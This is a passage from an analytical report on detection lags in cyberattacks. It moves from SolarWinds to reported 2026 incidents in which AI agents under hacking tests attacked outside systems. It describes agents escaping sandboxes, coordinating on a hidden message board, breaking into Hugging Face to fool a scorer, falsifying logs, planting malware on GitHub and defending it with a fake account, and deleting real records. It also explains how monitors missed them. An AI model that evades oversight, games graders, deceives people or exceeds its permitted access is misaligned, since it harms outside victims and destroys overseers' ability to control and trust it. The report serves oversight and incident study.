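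FireEye published its findings on 13 December, along with signatures that other organisations could use to search their own systems. The findings quickly explained older incidents. Volexity (2020) linked its three think-tank cases to the campaign the next day, and Palo Alto Networks realised that the attack it had blocked in October was part of the campaign too. When Unit 42 searched its stored DNS records, it found look-ups of avsvmcloud.com from April to November, with a peak in July. These were a large-scale missed signal, but nobody had a reason to single out that domain until December.

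Two days after the publication, Microsoft and other companies took control of avsvmcloud.com. They used it to send infected machines a response that made SUNBURST shut down. This did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

Establishing when the attack had begun took longer. FireEye's first report dated the start of the campaign to spring 2020. By January 2021, Unit 42 had traced the altered software back to October 2019 and the attackers' first domains to August 2019. SolarWinds' chief executive revealed the January 2019 date on 19 May 2021, according to ChannelE2E, more than five months after FireEye found the backdoor.

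### Official reviews and the case against SolarWinds

At a Senate hearing on 23 February 2021, Mark Warner, the chairman of the intelligence committee, complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity systems had not detected the attack. The Washington Times reported concerns that the government might never have discovered it without a private company. Mandia told the House committees that victims in general had no idea attackers were in their networks until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

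Wired's later report complicates this criticism. The Justice Department detected the suspicious traffic six months before FireEye's alert and called in two of the best-placed companies in the industry, but the government failed to work out what it had seen. More sensitive monitoring would not necessarily have changed the outcome, though it might have produced similar warnings at other agencies and made the pattern easier to see.

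GAO's January 2022 review focused on how agencies responded once they knew of the attack. CISA had issued an emergency directive on 13 December 2020, the day FireEye published its findings. Agencies told GAO that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. SC Magazine reports that officials largely blamed legal restrictions, and that many exchanges were done manually by email because there was no automated channel. Agencies had also preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. But agencies found that working with private companies made the response more efficient.

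In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging fraud and internal control failures related to cybersecurity risks that the company allegedly knew about (SEC, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, 2023). The allegations covered the period from the company's stock market listing in October 2018 to its announcement of the attack in December 2020.

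The case ended without a penalty. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped its remaining claims for good. SolarWinds and Brown only had to give up any claims of their own against the government over the lawsuit. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion, so the outcome does not settle whether SolarWinds could have found the attackers sooner.

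### The lag from entry, test and update

The table measures time up to 12 December 2020, when FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor. Others had noticed parts of the attack earlier. For example, Volexity had known since late 2019 that hackers were targeting the think tank, and Palo Alto Networks had blocked an attack in October 2020. But nobody is known to have recognised the altered update before FireEye. The table gives ranges because only the months of the first two events are public.

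| Start | Date | Lag to recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to SolarWinds' network | January 2019 | 681 to 711 days |
| First altered copies of Orion | October 2019 | 408 to 438 days |
| Signing of the first malicious update | 24 March 2020 | 263 days |

The discovery lag is about 23 months, counted from the break-in at SolarWinds because that was already a hostile act. It could be somewhat shorter if the January 2019 date for the break-in is wrong, since that date rests on the chief executive's statement. The 408 to 438 days counted from the October changes are useful mainly for judging SolarWinds' own checks, because those changes did customers no harm.

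For customers, the 263 days matter most, and even that figure slightly overstates how long they had to detect the backdoor. It stayed dormant for 12 to 14 days, so a customer who installed the update on the day SolarWinds signed it would have seen no traffic until about 5 April. This fits well with Unit 42's records, in which the look-ups begin in April. If the Justice Department's investigators had found the backdoor when they first saw its traffic in late May, the lag from signing to discovery would have been about two months instead of almost nine.

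## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026: the victim noticed before the developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on their test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff and tools had picked up signs of trouble since late May, but the company did not realise until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

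### What the agents were doing

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

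The agents fetched software packages from a shared internal store and discovered they could also use it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's staff came across this message board more than once before the company understood how much it mattered.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

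Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the required answer to any task without solving it. But they had inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing for July because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

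Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials, and the reasoning they saw was about deceiving the scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Stuxnet and SUNBURST were built to hide from people, but concealment explains little of OpenAI's delay in noticing what its agents were doing.

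### OpenAI's signals and decisions

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Its report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store had failed, and agents had taken control of it | Took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
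| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to internal accounts | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face's evidence matched OpenAI's | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Agents in a training run first used the package store to reach the internet on 26 May. The first of these signals came at around the same time, when an internal team observed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

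Doing nothing in May probably made the later trouble worse. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports that on 11 June the company began training a new, highly persistent model that could read the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the research model's training runs. Some agents had also earned rewards for getting around their restrictions, which made such behaviour more likely.

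The alert of 27 June was a much better opportunity. The monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, a check of which services other computers offer and a common sign of an intruder exploring a network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. The responders had a largely correct explanation 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

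OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so a port sweep could look like a normal part of it. Workload may also have contributed. *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that the company often runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The responders do not seem to have known how far the agents had got. The day before, agents had given themselves administrator access to the package store, but OpenAI's report does not mention anyone finding this until July.

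Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. As with the Morris worm, overload attracted attention that quieter activity had not. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised add-ons, which showed that someone or something had taken control of the store. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws involved. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one of the flaws to the software's maker.

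These were sensible repairs to a compromised program, but they did not address what the agents would do when they started again. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not then know about the message board or see the importance of the agents' communication. But the on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco. Later on 8 July they set up a new message board in the rebuilt store.

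OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs. Axios' description fits 27 June better, because by then the alarm had worked and the responders had understood a good part of what it meant.

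Reuters' sources also said that before the July attack, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not link either to the attack. The notes may have been part of the message board, which nobody outside OpenAI knew about at the time.

### Detection at Hugging Face

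Hugging Face had no way of knowing about any of this. The agents first extracted internal information from one of its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. They ran their own commands there that afternoon, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the recovered actions. Of about 17,600 in total, 7,677 took place on that Saturday and 3,892 on the Sunday.

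Hugging Face found the intrusion through anomaly detection assisted by a language model. Its systems produce a constant stream of security alerts, most of them harmless. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model separates real signals from noise, and several signals taken together revealed the break-in. Combining signals partly addresses the problem of false alarms, since an event that looks innocent alone may look hostile beside two or three others.

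Hugging Face does not give the exact time of detection, but its post of Thursday 16 July places it "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July or later, the lag from the first extraction was at least about two days and at most five. The company says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a signal may have appeared over the weekend and gone unread for a time.

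Once staff knew about the break-in, they used AI again to reconstruct it. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

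The investigators correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from beginning to end. They also thought it was built on a tool for security research, which was close to the truth. They did not know which model it used, and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. In both cases, they assumed that an attacker had chosen to use AI. Coverage as late as 20 July did not identify the source of the attack, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the break-in only to an "AI agent framework".

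Hugging Face therefore recognised the attack, and the role of AI in it, several days before anyone knew that no person had ordered it. In RAND's exercise, the players learned of the attack first and of the AI agents later. Hugging Face identified the agents quickly from the speed and number of their actions, but could not tell from its logs whether anyone had sent them.

### The evidence that matched

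OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The announcement described autonomous agents that resembled a security-research tool and worked from many short-lived sandboxes, but it gave no server or account names that OpenAI could have compared with its own records. OpenAI had been running hacking tests on agents in sandboxes, and less than two weeks earlier it had found that such agents had taken over an internal system. Anyone who knew this and read the announcement had good reason to check for a connection. None of the published accounts mentions anyone at OpenAI making the connection that day.

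OpenAI first began to recognize what its agents had done because of a different attack. The agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about them at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and at first nothing connected the two. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators to trace them to OpenAI.

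Responders were also slow compared with the agents. They began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

The investigation led to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI does not name. The agents had been using someone else's leaked login to keep files there. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Three things then came together:

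- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, because its own investigators knew the intruder had them.
- The same storage account had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the name of the OpenAI server that ran the package store.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. An unrelated attacker would have been very unlikely to use the same storage account, and the server name pointed directly to OpenAI.

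Hugging Face may therefore have had the best clue to the attacker's identity before OpenAI called, although neither company says when its investigators first noticed the server name. Each company had part of the evidence, and a routine request to replace some passwords led them to combine it.

OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios.

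### Dates that seem to disagree

The companies and Reuters give several dates for the start of the attack, mostly because they refer to different events. OpenAI dates the start to 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were active in another company's sandbox. They used that sandbox as a base and did not get into Hugging Face's internal systems until 11 July.

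This also explains why Hugging Face's timeline covers about four and a half days but describes a two-and-a-half-day intrusion, in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The shorter period runs from the first extraction on 11 July to the last recorded action, at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration, so early articles may give a different figure.

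Reuters reported on 25 July that an agent had tried to break out around 9 July. OpenAI's later report describes two agents that each gained control of the machine beneath their sandbox on 9 July, one of which went on to reach the internet. Reuters was probably describing one of these two, without knowing that others had got out on 8 July.

The sources also differ on when the companies first spoke. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that it was on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July. Both can be true if the first message was an ordinary customer inquiry that never reached the people Reuters spoke to. OpenAI said the Reuters article contained several inaccuracies but did not tell Reuters what they were.

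Reuters could not establish why OpenAI's staff were searching their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The alert on the 19th probably prompted the search, although it would not explain any search on the 18th.

### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they studied dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the company's safeguards and response. The account of what OpenAI noticed, and what it decided each time, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publishing theirs.

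The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not question the research model behind most of the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the investigators say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

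OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding of falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The known cases were trials and easy to spot, so they do not undermine the timeline, but they weaken the assumption that logs always record an agent's actions faithfully.

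*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics of the arrangement. One, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, argues that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider how closely they can scrutinize those companies without losing it.

### The lag for the developer and the victim

The table counts calendar days to three later events.

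| Start | To Hugging Face's announcement (16 July) | To OpenAI's alert (19 July) | To the match (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forbidden internet access, 26 May | 51 days | 54 days | 55 days |
| Internet access after testing resumed, 8 July | 8 days | 11 days | 12 days |
| First extraction from Hugging Face, 11 July | 5 days | 8 days | 9 days |

OpenAI's discovery lag for the July attack was 12 days. The 55-day figure better measures how long its agents had been getting out before the company realised that they had attacked somebody. That period covers several groups of agents and more than one flaw, but the agents got out through the same package store, and the research model had been trained while that route was open. Counting from 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to get out, would make the lag 73 days.

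OpenAI did see warning signs in the meantime. Its first alarm came within about a day of the first internet access, and by 5 July it knew that agents had taken over an internal system. But it did not realise until 20 July that they had got out and broken into another company. Even on the least favourable reading of its dates, Hugging Face recognised the attack on its own systems within five days, so it was faster than OpenAI.

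On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used leaked logins to create a repository on Hugging Face's public platform and run a small program there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention it. Because the logins were valid, the activity may have looked like that of ordinary users.

OpenAI has now deployed monitoring that reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had made a different decision from the one it made on 27 June. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they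 can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### The wiki incident

In September 2026 the Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had also used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board. By Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. Some 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly in early July. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that people searching the open web made the discovery, not a monitoring system. They made it on 4 September, 103 days after the first post. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not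 disclose the incident, but it has not said when it knew.

Nolan reports that activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took to mean that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If that happened on 22 June, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating on an outside website five days before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. This evidence is circumstantial, but unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks.

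The full extent is still unclear. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found traces of agents on other websites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding more.

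## AI agents in British and Anthropic tests, 2026: found by a traffic alert and by rereading logs

In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, two other organisations found that AI agents in hacking tests had attacked outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed after three days because one of its agents set off a network alert. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received no alert and found four incidents by rereading old records. The earliest had happened at least six months before.

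### The British tests

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks where an AI agent has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and, as OpenAI had done, it switched off the filters against hacking. It did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

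In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent and, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions.

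That agent ran for 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. The agent wrongly concluded that a small open-source program called myNetwork was connected to the test. It hid malware in a change it proposed to the program on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then invented a second user to vouch for the change. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

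A mistake in the set-up probably explains part of the unsanctioned behaviour. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that some agents on the new, harder range received the instructions for the old one. These agents believed they could not solve the task within its rules. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

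### The alert of 28 July

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's responders had been much slower on 19 July.

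AISI was partly lucky to get the alert. Its agents were allowed to use the internet, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would not have stood out. The agent tried to use Tor to get around GitHub's checks on new accounts. According to The Hacker News, this failed, and the agent then found another way to register. If it had tried that first, the alert might have come later or not at all.

AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days when the first unsanctioned action took place on 25 July.

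### The student who warned the project

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had also recognised the attack. He came across the change to myNetwork while looking for open-source projects to contribute to, and posted a warning on the project's page that it contained hidden malware.

Reuters (2026), which checked archived messages from the exchange, reports that the agent denied this and used its second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to defend itself. The replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment and consulted Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which helped him confirm that he was right. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons".

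Reuters dates the exchange only to the last week of July, but Demir must have posted his warning no later than an hour after the alert, because the agent answered him and AISI had ended all the runs by then. He very probably posted it before the alert, because the argument went through several rounds and the agent replaced its malicious code more than once.

It is less clear when the maintainer became suspicious. AISI says a human maintainer caught the code, but Reuters' account suggests Demir saw the problem first and persuaded the maintainer. Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

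AISI seems not to have heard about either person's suspicion before its own alert. Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, and learned it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him afterwards. SC Media reports that GitHub had suspended one of the agent's accounts for hosting malicious code, and that the agent had appealed. GitHub and Demir had both seen hostile behaviour, but like Hugging Face's investigators earlier that month, they had no obvious way to tell whose agent it was.

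### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI. On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 runs. A transcript is the stored record of what a model wrote and did. On the first day Anthropic found suspicious cases and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April:

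- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target. It got into a database of live customer or business records and later deleted some of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
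- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The tests came from Irregular, an outside company. The test instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a very similar case at Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

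Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look, so the months of delay came from nobody having looked, not from the incidents being hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A sample is unlikely to catch something this rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a random hundredth about a 6% chance. Anthropic does not say how large its samples were. A reviewer who read one of those six transcripts would also have had to realise that the systems in it were real.

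### The incident that the first search missed

In August Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents and would now examine Anthropic's. The transcripts included a set that the July search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. That set contained a record of a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

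Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the omission. In July the company had looked only at runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. There were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search them, and the agents missed this set.

The evidence of the January incident had therefore been in storage all along, outside the part of the archive that Anthropic searched. A partial search is especially likely to miss evidence when the fault is a misconfiguration, because nobody has a reliable list of the tests it affected. Investigators who choose records according to which tests they think were connected can repeat the original mistake.

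Anthropic's second search avoided much of this problem. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan checked the transcripts themselves for signs of the internet, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

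That result is much more reassuring than the first one, although it does not rule out milder incidents and depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models. Such judgements can be wrong. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads stored transcripts including the models' written reasoning, on the incidents it had already found. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated and so judged that nobody was being harmed. Even a complete log can mislead a reader who relies on the agent's own account of its actions.

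Anthropic also benefited from keeping its records. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as many companies do with their logs, the January transcripts would have been gone by the beginning of May.

### Whether the victims noticed

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations identified in its first search, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic says it has since notified everyone affected, but it does not say whether the others had noticed anything.

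In the July cases, the models used basic techniques and exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. Even a victim who noticed the activity might have mistaken it for the work of an ordinary intruder.

The malicious package attracted more attention. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. Software, at least, recognised the package as harmful, but Anthropic's account does not mention anyone tracing it to an AI test.

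### The lags in days and months

| Case | Start | Recognition | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3 days |
| Anthropic, earliest incident in the first search | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182 to 242 days |

The last two rows show ranges because Anthropic gives only the months, not the days. Each lag runs from the first unauthorised action against an outside system to the operator's recognition of it. If Demir's recognition of an attack counts, the lag in the myNetwork case was probably shorter than AISI's three days.

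Anthropic's runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they had ended long before anyone recognised what had happened. Someone monitoring them live would have had a day or so to stop them. By the time Anthropic searched its records, it could only tell the victims and repair its tests.

The agents in Anthropic's four incidents did not try to hide their actions. The long delays in detection reflect how little anyone examined the transcripts, and they don't show how long an agent could stay hidden if it tried.

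### How far the agents were rogue

None of these agents escaped from a sealed environment. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and it reports that none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. All of the agents were working on assigned tasks, which were to break into computers. There is no report that any of them copied itself elsewhere or tried to keep running after its test.

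Some of AISI's agents went further than Anthropic's. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The agent in the myNetwork case edited its earlier work to make it look harmless after Demir challenged it. AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete the task.

By the Institute for Security and Technology's narrow definition, AISI did not lose control, since it could stop the agents as soon as it knew what they were doing. The agents do fit the broader meaning of "rogue" to a limited extent, because for up to three days they acted against real people in ways that AISI had not approved and did not know about. Anthropic's cases fit that meaning less well, because the agents had instructions to attack, no limits on where to look for the hidden data, and false information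 about the internet.

People disagree about how much that false information excuses the models. In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. It withdrew that view in September, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

Anthropic's later experiments gave it good reason to change its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to continue.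 When told explicitly that a server was on the public internet, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the institute's own incident. In simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic now calls the AISI episode "a serious failure of alignment", and that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

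## What ended the lag: the cases compared with larger samples

The time from start to recognition in these cases ranges from a few hours to at least 13 years. The attack on Hugging Face has two rows in the table because the victim and the developer recognised it separately.

| Case | Start | First alarm | Recognition | Understanding | Trigger | Who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988, 5 pm or 9 pm | 2 November, about 10 pm | 2 November, 11:40 pm | Mostly by 4 November 1988 | Overloaded computers | Administrators at Berkeley |
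| Stuxnet | 15 November 2007 (upload) | 22 July 2009 (probable) | 17 June 2010 | Target September 2010, earliest version February 2013 | Crashing computers | VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company |
| fast16 | 30 August 2005 (compile date) | None known | 2019 | May 2026, still incomplete | Search of old malware and a leaked list | Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | Late May 2020 | 12 December 2020 | Backdoor December 2020, date of entry May 2021 | Unknown phone on an employee's account | FireEye, a victim |
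| Hugging Face attack, victim's side | 11 July 2026 | Not published | By 16 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Several weak signals combined | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face attack, developer's side | 26 May 2026 (first internet access), 8 July (this attack) | About 26 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | Alert about internal accounts, then a match with the victim's evidence | OpenAI, with Hugging Face |
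| AISI's tests | 25 July 2026 | By 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Main events within days | Traffic through Tor | AISI |
| Anthropic, first search | April 2026 | None at Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | September 2026 | Search of stored transcripts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | None at Anthropic | August 2026 | September 2026 | Collecting transcripts for METR | Anthropic |

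We count the attack on Hugging Face as understood on the dates of the two companies' technical reports, which Forlini (2026) gives in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

In three of the cases, somebody saw a strong sign long before recognition. The gap was 55 days at OpenAI, more than six months for SolarWinds and probably 330 days for Stuxnet.

### Sorting the triggers

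People discovered the Morris worm and Stuxnet by investigating computers that were slow or kept crashing. Somebody will usually look into faults like these even if no security tool has raised an alarm.

An unexpected device exposed the intruders at FireEye, and unusual account activity alerted OpenAI on 19 July. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can avoid most malware scanners, but the system that manages the owner's account records new devices and odd requests.

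AISI's agents attracted attention through odd traffic. The Justice Department and OpenAI had similar signals but did not understand them at the time. The Justice Department saw its Orion server contact an unfamiliar system, and OpenAI's staff traced a port sweep to their own agents. AISI's signal was easier to recognize because Tor traffic from a test machine has few innocent explanations.

Searches of old material revealed fast16, Anthropic's four incidents and the earliest version of Stuxnet. Such a search works only if someone has kept the material and has a reason to go through it.

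An outside warning alone did not end the lag in any row of the table, but the table shows only who recognised each attack first. Most other victims depended on a warning. SolarWinds' customers generally learned of the backdoor from FireEye's announcement or from the authorities. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Several cases don't fit into one group. At Hugging Face, a language model combined signals that might each have looked harmless. At OpenAI, the account alert revealed an attack on the company's own systems, but connecting the agents with the earlier break-in took evidence from Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of *Reuters* reporting. At FireEye, the unknown phone revealed an intruder but not the altered update.

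### Dwell times in Mandiant's investigations

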